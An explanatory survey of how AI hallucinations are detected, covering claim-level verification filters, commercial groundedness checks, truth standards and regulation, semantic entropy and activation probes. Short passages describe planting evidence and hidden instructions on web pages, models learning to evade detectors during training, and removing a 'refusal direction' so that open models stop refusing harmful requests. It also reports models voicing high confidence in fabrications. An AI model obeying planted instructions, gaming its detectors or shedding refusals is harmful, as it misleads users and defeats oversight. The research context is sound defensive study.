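> The Orsby Bridge opened in 1931 and carries about 9,000 vehicles a day. Its designer, Ines Varga, also designed the town's railway station. It is the loveliest bridge in the county. It closed for repairs in March and has not reopened.

A verification filter starts by splitting the answer into single claims. Later steps handle each claim separately, so "It closed for repairs in March" has to become "The Orsby Bridge closed for repairs in March". *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on scoring such splits, calls this rewriting decontextualisation.

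The filter then drops anything that evidence could not settle. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) defines a verifiable claim as one that "can be objectively verified as true or false", which excludes the sentence about the loveliest bridge.

Next, the filter searches for evidence on each remaining claim, and a language model judges whether that evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. The filter then acts on the verdict. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, includes a prompt with strict rules for the judging step. The judging model may call a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it. If the evidence never mentions the subject, the verdict is "insufficient".

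| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | The council's history page gives 1913. | Contradicted | Correct the year |
| It carries about 9,000 vehicles a day. | A recent traffic count gives 9,140. | Supported | Keep |
| Ines Varga designed it. | The history page names her. | Supported | Keep |
| Varga designed the town's railway station. | No source names the station's designer. | Undecided | Flag as unconfirmed |
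| The bridge closed for repairs in March. | A newspaper reported the closure in April. | Supported | Keep |
| It has not reopened. | A council notice announces its reopening on 2 June. | Contradicted | Replace with the reopening date |

A mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong even when the other steps work. If the filter doesn't split the first sentence, it has to give one verdict on a wrong date and a correct traffic count, so it either blocks the correct count or lets the wrong date through. If it splits a sentence carelessly and drops the name of the town, the claim "Varga designed the railway station" might match a page about a station somewhere else.

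The filter can also misjudge which claims are checkable. If it treats "the loveliest bridge in the county" as a factual claim, it will find no evidence to settle it and may delete harmless praise. Treating a factual claim as opinion is worse. "Engineers voted it the loveliest bridge in the county" contains the same praise but also claims that a vote took place. A filter that exempts the sentence as opinion will pass it even if the vote was invented.

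If the search finds the newspaper report from April but misses the notice from June, the filter will mark "It has not reopened" as supported, even though the judging model reasoned correctly from the evidence it received. A search that matches wording can also return evidence that only looks relevant, as *Fact in Fragments* (2025) describes. For example, a page about the Orsby Road Bridge, which did open in 1931, would seem to confirm the wrong date.

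Even with the right evidence, the judging model can fail to detect that two digits are swapped and accept 1931. It can also call the station claim false just because the evidence doesn't address it, though Varga may well have designed the station.

Even correct verdicts can lead to a bad edit. If the filter deletes the false claim "has not reopened" and keeps "closed for repairs in March", every remaining statement about the closure is true, but the tourist will still think the bridge is shut.

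### How well verifiers work

The method began as a way to grade models. *FActScore* (2023) split long answers into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and scored an answer by

score = facts supported by the chosen source / all facts in the answer.

Three of the six claims in the bridge answer are supported, so it scores 0.5. This measure gives every fact equal weight and does not distinguish contradicted claims from undecided ones. It also ignores omissions, so a chatbot that wrote only "Ines Varga designed the Orsby Bridge" would score 1. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the method assumes that sources do not conflict and that nobody could dispute whether they support a fact. The first assumption fails here because the April report and the June notice conflict.

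SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaced the fixed source with web searches. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as using GPT-3.5 for the language tasks and Google for the evidence. SAFE could therefore check subjects that no single source covers, but it needed many searches to do so.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with newer ones. The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers that people labelled claim by claim. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over this test and a second one.

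| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer, a small language model, to run the whole process itself. It groups claims about the same subject and searches only when its confidence in a group is low, so it might need only one search for the bridge's opening date, designer and traffic. It still let through more than a third of the unsupported claims.

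Claude Opus 4.8 came close to EAVer without looking anything up, which supports the argument that a knowledgeable guard can catch many errors on its own. But on the second test, Claude let through 69 percent of unsupported claims, compared with 42 percent for EAVer. EAVer had an advantage there because its training examples came from the same dataset.

Another benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, isolates the judging step by supplying the evidence with each claim. It contains 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, and people have labelled each claim as supported or not. The benchmark measures

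balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2,

so guessing scores 50 percent. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6 percent for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model. A year later, Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, reported 79.5 percent for a system that combines three models, about the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard. Their company sells the system, but they released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

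GauntletScore, which counts evidence against a claim only when two of its models agree, kept 81.9 percent of supported claims and caught 77.2 percent of unsupported ones. One of those models, used alone, kept 89.1 percent but caught only 66.6 percent. A company choosing between the two would have to decide whether its users mind losing supported claims more than seeing unsupported ones.

These figures look worse when errors are rare. The largest of the 11 datasets had 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore accepted 84.9 percent of the supported claims and flagged 90.8 percent of the unsupported ones. It therefore flagged about 2,280 supported claims and about 1,152 unsupported ones, so about two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

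Small errors in mostly accurate text are particularly hard to catch. In a dataset of news summaries, where a typical error was a swapped name or a wrong quantity, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, 12 more than the model used alone. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares numbers automatically, but across the whole benchmark this rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. A crude version of such a rule might reject "about 9,000 vehicles" because the traffic count was 9,140.

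### Groundedness filters in commercial products

Commercial filters usually check whether an answer follows from a document the customer supplies, rather than running an open-ended search for evidence. This is useful because models add unsupported details even when they have the document. Hobbs and Hinson cite October 2026 results from the company Vectara, in which the latest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent when summarising supplied texts.

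IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian, judges both harm and groundedness, meaning whether a source document supports an answer. Padhi (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, reports an AUROC of 0.871 on tests for harmful content and 0.854 on tests for hallucination in answers based on documents. One model can make both judgements, but it also needs the source document to judge groundedness. According to Ollama, which distributes models, a version from April 2026 had a balanced accuracy of about 76 percent on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark.

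IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a filter for hate, abuse and profanity that is on by default in watsonx, IBM's platform for running models. Granite Guardian is off by default, and IBM states that customers can use it on watsonx only to filter user input. Groundedness is a property of the model's answer, so a developer who wants to check it would apparently have to run Granite Guardian separately, a use IBM describes in Granite Guardian's documentation.

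Microsoft's version highlights the unsupported parts of an answer, and can also explain the problem and rewrite the text. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a patient's name is Kevin in a medical summary but Jane in the source, and the software corrects the summary to match.

Amazon's filter gives each answer a grounding score and blocks it if the score is below the customer's threshold. A higher threshold therefore blocks more answers, whereas raising the threshold for a harm score usually blocks fewer. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a bank whose source lists a charge of 23.99 percent for late credit card payments. An answer that gives 23.99 percent as the card's transaction charge is ungrounded, even though the number appears in the source. A separate relevance score is for answers that are grounded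 but do not address the question.

All these filters compare an answer with a source and take the source as correct. In another of Microsoft's examples, the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and a chatbot asked for the current rate answers 5 percent. The software changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%" and omits the date. If the rate has risen to 5 percent since July 2024, the filter has replaced a true answer with a false one that is still grounded in the source. Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and current. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that the company also acknowledged, when it launched the correction feature, that the tool does not guarantee accuracy.

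A true answer can fail a grounding check because it goes beyond the source. AWS treats any information that isn't in the source as ungrounded, so a source that names only the capitals of Britain and Japan doesn't support "Paris is the capital of France". The stricter of its two versions, which is the default, lowers the score even for a reasonable inference or a conversational phrase.

An answer grounded in a source is most likely to be true when the source determines the fact. A bank's official list of fees largely determines what the bank charges, so an answer that matches the current list is very likely to be right. A newspaper's report of an election result does not determine who won, so an answer can match the report and still be wrong. Groundedness filters are therefore better suited to questions about a company's own products and rules than to questions about the world.

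### Checking an answer by logic

Amazon also sells a stricter check for answers about a company's rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and software turns it into rules in formal logic. One of AWS's examples amounts to this:

if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible for parental leave.

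A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. Language models translate the question and answer into values for the three variables in the leave rule. A program called a solver then proves that the answer follows from the rule and returns "valid".

The proof is reliable only if the translation is accurate. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that the language models can make translation mistakes, so several of them translate the same text independently, and the share that agree becomes a confidence score. A "valid" result also covers only the details that the rules have variables for. For example, a student's claim that a fake doctor's note entitles them to submit homework late may be found "valid" if no variable records whether a note is fake.

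The result also depends on how a rule is written. Suppose the example above is the only rule, and the chatbot tells a full-time employee with six months of service that leave is available. The rule grants leave after 12 months but does not deny it before then, so the answer does not contradict it. The result is "satisfiable", meaning the answer could be true or false. The company has to state that nobody else is eligible before the solver can mark the answer "invalid".

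In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. AWS has also advertised a maximum accuracy of 99 percent. Neither claim covers errors caused by an out-of-date handbook. The check doesn't block invalid answers, so the customer's software has to handle them.

### Slack's check for things that do not exist

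The workplace messaging service Slack uses a much simpler check. Its assistant, Slackbot, sometimes invents links, channels or colleagues. Slack replaces them with a tag such as "Channel not found" and advises users who see one to review the rest of the answer carefully.

The check works because Slack has a complete list of the channels and users in each workspace, so a channel missing from the list does not exist. In an open-ended search, finding nothing would leave the claim undecided. The software does not have to judge meaning or tone, but it cannot detect when Slackbot links to the wrong file, if that file exists, or misreports a real message.

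Slack controls offensive output separately. Administrators can set its content safety filters to "Maximum", "Default" or "None". The default setting's targets include hate speech, sexual content, violent language and attacks on the assistant. Slack says a company may want a weaker setting to avoid blocking legitimate work, such as searches for security information. All its other AI protections stay on at "None", so a company can relax its rules on offensive content and presumably still receive warnings about invented channels.

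A similar check would help with the invented article on sleep by Hartley and Osei, although no catalogue includes every journal, so a missing title would be strong evidence but not proof. Legal citations also suit this kind of check because courts keep records of their decisions. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that by November 2026 listed 2,292 court cases involving invented or suspect AI content. Looking up a citation can show that no such case exists, though not whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument.

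### When the evidence fails

Missing evidence is the most common problem for obscure subjects. If a filter blocks every claim that the evidence doesn't settle, it will remove many true statements about small towns, minor languages and recent events, as happened with the search-based safeguard tested on GlobalLies. Passing all of these claims will let through most fabrications, because nobody has published a page denying, for example, that Ines Varga designed the station. Flagging the claims avoids both errors but leaves the user to check them.

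Outdated evidence is hard to notice because the filter still finds a clear answer. A source's date helps only if the filter can also account for how quickly the fact changes. A page from 2010 is good evidence for the year a bridge opened, but not for whether the bridge is open today.

People can also plant evidence. A hotel owner who wants chatbots to call a rival hotel unsafe can publish the accusation on several websites that appear unrelated. A filter that treats the sites as independent will greatly overestimate the probability that the accusation is true. Suppose it starts at even odds and treats each site as three times as likely to carry the accusation if it is true as if it is false. Five sites then raise the odds to 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or a probability of 99.6 percent. If the filter detects that all five copied one source, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75 percent. GauntletScore has a rule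 that counts evidence with a common origin once. Hobbs and Hinson did not test it against planted sources, and applying it would require evidence of who copied whom.

A planted page may also contain hidden instructions to the model. By default, AWS doesn't apply its other filters, including the one that detects such attacks, to text that a customer marks as a grounding source. That makes sense for a trusted source, such as a bank's own list of fees, but a developer who uses pages from the open web as grounding sources should mark them for the other filters as well.

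Users can introduce unsupported claims too. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested whether models question a premise that appears only in the user's question, by adding an invented premise to each of a set of school mathematics problems. Some premises were useless for the calculation, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", while others supplied a missing number, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". One model responded to a useless premise by saying that the problem contained no financial information, but when the premise supplied a price, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42.

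In four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, a usable premise reduced the share of responses that objected to the question by 8 to 30 percentage points. This may be reasonable, since people who say "given that" often want a calculation based on that assumption. Madiraju's premises were also unsupported, not shown to be false, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones.

Madiraju did not find the same weakness in checking models, despite expecting to. When the models judged finished solutions, the three smaller ones flagged an invented fact about as often as a missing step. The largest flagged only 5 percent of solutions with a missing step and 29 percent of those with an invented fact, so it still missed most of the invented facts.

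A verification filter should check the premises of a question separately from the answer. If a tourist asks how old the Orsby Bridge was in 1981, "given that it opened in 1931", the answer "50 years" is correct arithmetic. If the bridge opened in a different year, the filter can detect the error only by comparing the tourist's date with the council's records.

### Who sets the standard of truth

Someone still has to decide whether the council's records are good enough and how much doubt a filter should allow. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, made the most detailed early proposal for a public standard. They proposed judging AI systems by whether their statements are true rather than whether the systems believe them, because outsiders can check a statement without establishing what a model believes.

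No system can avoid every error, so Evans and colleagues propose banning "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An evaluator first uses all the evidence now available to judge how likely the statement is to be false, then asks whether an AI system could have recognised this at the time, perhaps by putting the same question to similar systems.

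The chatbot's claim that the Orsby Bridge has not reopened was false but not negligent if the chatbot made it an hour after the bridge reopened and before the council had published its notice. The claim was negligent if the chatbot made it in August and other chatbots with web access gave the correct answer. The standard would become stricter as AI systems improved. Evans and colleagues would also increase penalties sharply with the severity of the falsehood.

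Under the proposal, one kind of institution would certify systems before release and another would judge complaints afterwards. Cheap software could screen most statements, and panels of experts or juries of ordinary people could judge the difficult ones. The software would be useful only if it predicted what the slower investigation would conclude. Verifiers in 2026 fall well short of this standard for unsupported claims in general, though a check such as Slack's might already meet it for a narrow class of facts.

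Evans and colleagues also describe how their proposal could go wrong. A government or company might capture the institution and use it for propaganda or censorship. Even an honest institution might entrench today's beliefs, because AI systems would avoid any claim that evaluators had once penalised. Evans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to treat many verdicts as provisional and review them even if nobody complains.

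A verdict on a claim can change because the fact changes, as when a closed bridge reopens, or because the accepted judgement of the evidence changes. In February 2021, for example, Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, citing investigations into the virus's origin. Nobody had proved the claim, but Facebook no longer treated the question as settled.

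A filter can prepare for both kinds of change by storing each verdict with its date and sources, and rechecking the claim when a source changes. Models trained on a filter's old verdicts are harder to correct because they have already learned those verdicts.

### Rules that already demand accuracy

Some governments have made accuracy a legal or contractual requirement. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public. An April draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text requires providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content, which is more realistic because no provider could have met the draft's standard. The same article requires content to uphold "core socialist values".

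In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from favouring "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts, and to obtain documentation from vendors and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

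The two sets of rules differ greatly in scope, because the US order covers government purchases and the Chinese measures cover public services. But in both, the government that demands accuracy also states which political values or dogmas matter. A company might comply by tuning its filter to the government's view of a disputed subject and calling the result accurate. The US requirement to acknowledge uncertainty offers some protection against this, if agencies enforce it for claims the government favours as well as those it dislikes.

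Courts have an easier task when they restrict themselves to narrow facts, because lawyers with opposing politics can agree on whether a quotation appears in a judgment. In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule for filings prepared with generative AI. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the rule would require a human to verify the cited authorities and quotations before filing.

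### Whether to block contested claims

The case for blocking contested claims is strongest when an error could do serious harm. A chatbot that wrongly calls a vaccine dangerous might discourage thousands of people from taking it, and a later correction would not reach all of them. The rule for weighing falsehood against harm would then favour blocking even a claim that is probably true.

That rule depends on a reasonable estimate of the probability, which contested claims lack. Evans and colleagues note, for example, that well-informed people confidently disagree about how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. A verifier could find respectable sources for either view, and its verdict might depend on which ones the search returned first. If the vaccine does have a dangerous side effect, blocking early reports of it could also hurt the people the filter was meant to protect.

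Evans and colleagues suggest regulating confidence instead. A system could not state as fact that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but it could present this as its interpretation and add that many people disagree. They would even allow a system to suggest that the Earth is flat if it admitted that almost every scientist disagrees. One objection is that companies would attach warnings to everything and users would stop reading them. Evans and colleagues reply that users find excessive caveats irritating, which gives developers a reason to use them sparingly. They concede that a skilled deceiver might mislead people even with tentative statements, and suggest requiring systems to state the consensus view whenever they depart from it.

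Rewriting a contested claim to report the disagreement suits a filter better than blocking the claim. "A high minimum wage does not reduce employment" has no agreed verdict, but a verifier can check "Economists disagree about whether a high minimum wage reduces employment" against surveys of economists and published research. The rewrite also preserves information that a block would remove. Blocking is still justified when good evidence contradicts a claim and believing it could cause serious harm, as with a false statement that two drugs are safe to take together.

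The company would still have to decide how much disagreement makes a claim contested. Two dissenting economists out of a thousand probably should not be enough, while two hundred clearly should be. Users and critics can challenge that decision only if the company publishes the threshold and the sources its filter relies on.

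## Detecting error from the model's uncertainty and internal signals

A verification filter needs published sources, which don't exist for many claims, such as who designed a small town's railway station. Other methods need no sources because they look for signs of error in the model that wrote the answer. They examine how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question, how probable each word was, or the model's internal calculations as it wrote. The minimal-pair argument does not rule these methods out, because it assumes a filter that receives only the text, and two sentences that look equally plausible can still differ in these signals.

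### Asking the same question several times

Suppose a filter asks a chatbot ten times in which year the Orsby Bridge opened, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A model that learned the date well should repeat it, while a model that is guessing will probably give several dates. The filter sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, so that "1913" and "The bridge opened in 1913" count as one answer. It then calculates the semantic entropy,

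entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in a group and Σ adds up the terms for all groups. If seven answers give 1913, two give 1931 and one gives 1921, then with natural logarithms

entropy = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Ten answers that each gave a different year would have an entropy of 2.30 nats, the highest score for ten answers. Sorting the answers by meaning is essential because ten different wordings of "1913" would otherwise also score 2.30.

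Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers to the same question agree in meaning, so it misses errors that the model repeats consistently. If a chatbot gives the wrong year, 1931, all ten times, the entropy is 0, as it would be for ten identical correct answers. No threshold can catch this error without also flagging answers that are consistently right. This can happen when a model has learned the wrong year from a popular website. The method can also raise false alarms when a question has many correct answers. For example, ten correct answers to "Name a bridge in this county" may name ten different bridges.

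Farquhar and colleagues brought semantic entropy to wide attention with a 2024 paper in Nature. Yona and colleagues report that its AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, which means a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about four times in five. They report similar AUROCs for other measures of a model's confidence. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Most results for realistic factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85, a range in which removing most errors also removes many correct answers.

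Errors are harder to detect in long answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, adapted semantic entropy to answers of several paragraphs. For Llama-3.3-70B, the method's AUROC was 0.81 on short trivia questions, 0.71 on long factual answers and 0.60 on long medical answers. One likely reason is that two long answers to the same question can cover different points even when the model is not uncertain.

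Sampling did worse still in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), where no sampling method exceeded 0.55 on any of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The tests differ, so the fall from 0.79 to 0.55 does not mean that the method has stopped working. Belikova and Rykov point out that some benchmarks use mistakes models made naturally while others use errors constructed for the test, and that scores are directly comparable only if the labels, the units of text and the data are compatible. If a test supplies a ready-made wrong answer, a model's uncertainty about its own answer may have little to do with the label.

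Even where sampling works, it takes a lot of computation. For ten samples, the model has to generate ten times as much text, and the answers then have to be sorted by meaning.

### Confident errors

A signal that takes less computation comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the candidates for each token in a single answer. A token's entropy is close to 0 if one candidate has nearly all the probability, and high if many candidates are about equally likely. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested this signal on four families of open models and found an AUROC of 0.757.

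*PARALLAX* (2026) reports much weaker results. Wrong and right answers had almost the same token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents. TruthfulQA is a hard test because its questions invite common misconceptions, and a model trained on thousands of repetitions of a myth is likely to assign it a high probability. The two results are compatible if token probabilities help detect errors about facts that a model has barely learned, but not falsehoods that it has learned well.

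A model's stated confidence may predict its accuracy worse than guessing would. Mason and Anand's questions included well-known facts, surprising truths (wombat droppings are cube-shaped) and plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name or a conference talk that never took place. The models reported moderate confidence when they answered factual questions correctly, and their highest confidence when they elaborated on the inventions. Self-reported confidence predicted accuracy with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

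A filter could reverse the scale and treat high confidence as a warning, which would raise the score on this test from 0.28 to 0.72. This would be risky, because whether it helps depends on how many questions are about things invented to sound real, and most users ask about things that exist.

Mason and Anand also found that models generated fabricated citations with more confidence than real ones, plausibly because real references contain arbitrary details that are hard to predict, such as an unusual surname or an odd title. A model that makes up a reference can use common surnames and the usual words for the subject. An entropy filter might therefore measure less uncertainty in the citation of the invented Hartley and Osei article on sleep than in a genuine citation, and a library catalogue remains the better check.

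Every method based on uncertainty misses errors that a model makes confidently. Researchers use probes to study whether the model's internal calculations still contain evidence of these errors.

### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. In Llama-3.3-70B the list has 8,192 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on these numbers. To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements that they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and fit a weight for each number. The usual formula is

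probability of error = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 0.9 and 0.3 and a constant of −0.4. The sum would be 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers speak of a "truth direction" when a probe of this kind works.

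A probe could succeed by picking up wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this problem in a well-known 2023 result, in which Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a classifier given only the wording of the same statements scored 0.49, the same as guessing. In this test, at least, the activations contained information about truth beyond what was in the wording alone.

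Other probes have failed when statements were changed slightly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements at early layers sorted such statements almost perfectly. On negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0, so they consistently classified true statements as false and false ones as true. The probes may have learned which words go together. For example, "Canberra" goes with "capital of Australia" even in the false sentence "Canberra is not the capital of Australia." Probes at middle layers did not have this problem.

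Recognising a false statement is also easier than predicting a model's own mistakes. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at every layer of six models and averaged the scores. The probes distinguished simple true statements from false ones in the prompt with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.81 when they had to predict, before the model began answering a TruthfulQA question, whether its answer would contain an error.

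Part of the gap may come from predicting an answer that does not exist yet. A deeper reason is probably that prepared statements include many falsehoods the model would never produce, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia. The model's own mistakes occur mainly where it has learned nothing or learned something false, and there its activations are least likely to reflect the truth. A filter has to catch those mistakes, so the lower range is the better guide to how useful a probe would be.

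### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues built probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. They prompted models for detailed answers on subjects ranging from viral DNA to landmark court cases. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each person, organisation, date or citation in the answers and label it. They also added short trivia questions, bringing the training data to about 25,000 answers from five models.

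The labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude found 80.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged details. The researchers also counted an item as invented if Claude found too little information about it, so they presumably mislabeled some real but obscure people.

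The probe has two versions. The simple one leaves the model unchanged. The other also trains small additions to the model's weights (a technique called LoRA), which improves detection but can alter what the model writes. The table gives AUROC figures for Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were not trained on the medical or mathematical tests.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
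| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematical problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72 percent of invented items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of supported ones. If an answer contained 100 names, dates and citations, ten of them invented, the probe would flag about seven of the invented ones and nine real ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

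The probes may also miss false relations between real things, because they were trained to flag invented items. "Ines Varga designed the town's railway station" may be false even though both the engineer and the station exist. The probes' good results on mathematical problems, which contain no invented items, suggest that they learned something wider than their labels, but the researchers did not test how often the probes catch false relations of this kind.

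The method's main advantage is speed. A simple probe uses calculations the model makes anyway, so it can score each token as the model produces it. A site could then hold back an invented citation before users saw it. A verification filter is slower because it has to wait for a complete claim and then search for evidence.

A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot read its activations. It can instead pass the model's text through a second model and probe the second model's activations. When Obeso and colleagues tried this, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe examined text from its own model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the same approach to detect statements that a supplied document does not support. Each probe works only with the second model it was trained on. A company also has to set its own threshold if the error rate in its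 answers differs from that in the test data.

If a second model's activations are almost as informative as those of the model that wrote the answer, the probe cannot depend much on the writing model's own uncertainty. It may work more like a guard model with broad factual knowledge that flags unfamiliar names. Larger models made better detectors in these tests, which fits that explanation. All the detectors did worse on text from larger models, which may contain true facts that a smaller model never learned.

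Probes can also help train a model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used one set of probes to find doubtful claims in answers by Google's Gemma-3-12B. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. After training on these scores, and with the probes still running, the model was 58 percent less likely to hallucinate.

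Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model inventing less in its first attempt. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the unfinished answer, which reduced errors in the rest of it, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit would disappear if a company trained the model this way and then switched the probes off. Training a model to score well on a detector could also teach it to make errors the detector misses. Prasad and colleagues took the training scores from the activations of the original, unchanged model, which presumably makes this harder.

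### Unfamiliar subjects

A filter for a public chatbot will have to handle subjects its developers did not foresee. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 256 labelled claims from biographies written by the model Qwen-3-8B, then tested it on the model's answers about other subjects. The table compares the probe with token entropy, which needs no training data.

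| Subject of the answers | Probe trained on biographies | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies like those in training | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| A different set of biographies | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Cities | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Films | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Books | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Events | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Average of all eight unfamiliar sets | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The probe was clearly better than token entropy on the biographies it was trained for and worse almost everywhere else. It lost its advantage even on a different set of biographies. The labels may exaggerate the drop, because the labelling model had reference texts only for the first set of biographies and relied on its own knowledge for the rest. But that problem affects both columns, and token entropy did not get worse.

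A detector's accuracy can depend on the type of question as well as the subject. Srey and colleagues tested probes that read the final hidden state and found an average AUROC of 0.79 on new datasets with the same type of question, such as short factual questions. The average fell to 0.60 when the type changed, for example to multiple choice. A cruder measure, which combines token entropy with how much the layers' representations differ, fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. A developer who picks the detector with the best score on familiar data may therefore choose the wrong one for a public service, where the types of question vary.

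Other tests also found poor transfer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that performance dropped substantially when detectors moved from one dataset to another, and that no method did consistently well. In *PARALLAX*, one of the older types of probe averaged 0.88 over twelve models on one benchmark, but every method scored about 0.50 on a collection of legal texts. Probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* scored at least 0.997 on one dataset, but this result may not transfer either, because a detector can reach such a score by learning how the wrong answers were constructed.

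Obeso and colleagues' probes are the main exception. They did as well on medical answers as on the factual answers they were trained on, probably because the training data was about a hundred times larger than the set of biography claims and covered many more subjects. When the probes were trained only on short trivia answers, they scored about 0.10 lower on long answers, however many examples were used. The medical test may also have been closer to the training data than it looks, because the training prompts included biology.

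As of late 2026, a well-trained probe can reach about 0.9 on the kinds of answer and subject covered in its training. On others it may be little better than guessing, and the developer may not notice without newly labelled examples. Probes are therefore good for choosing which claims to look up, but they are a poor replacement for that step.

### Whether models hold falsehood and harm apart

If a model's activations contain information about both truth and harm, the model might represent them as two different properties or as one general signal that something is wrong.

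Research on refusals supports the first possibility. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the activations of open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues found a separate direction for harmfulness. Pushing a model's activations along this direction made it class a harmless request as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction made it refuse without the same change in how it classed the request. Together with the truth directions, these findings let researchers read truth, harmfulness and refusal from a model's activations.

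This evidence is weaker than it looks because the directions for truth and harmfulness came from separate experiments on different texts. Two probes can have different weights and still respond to some of the same features of a text. To test whether a model represents truth and harmfulness separately, researchers would need to measure both on the same statements.

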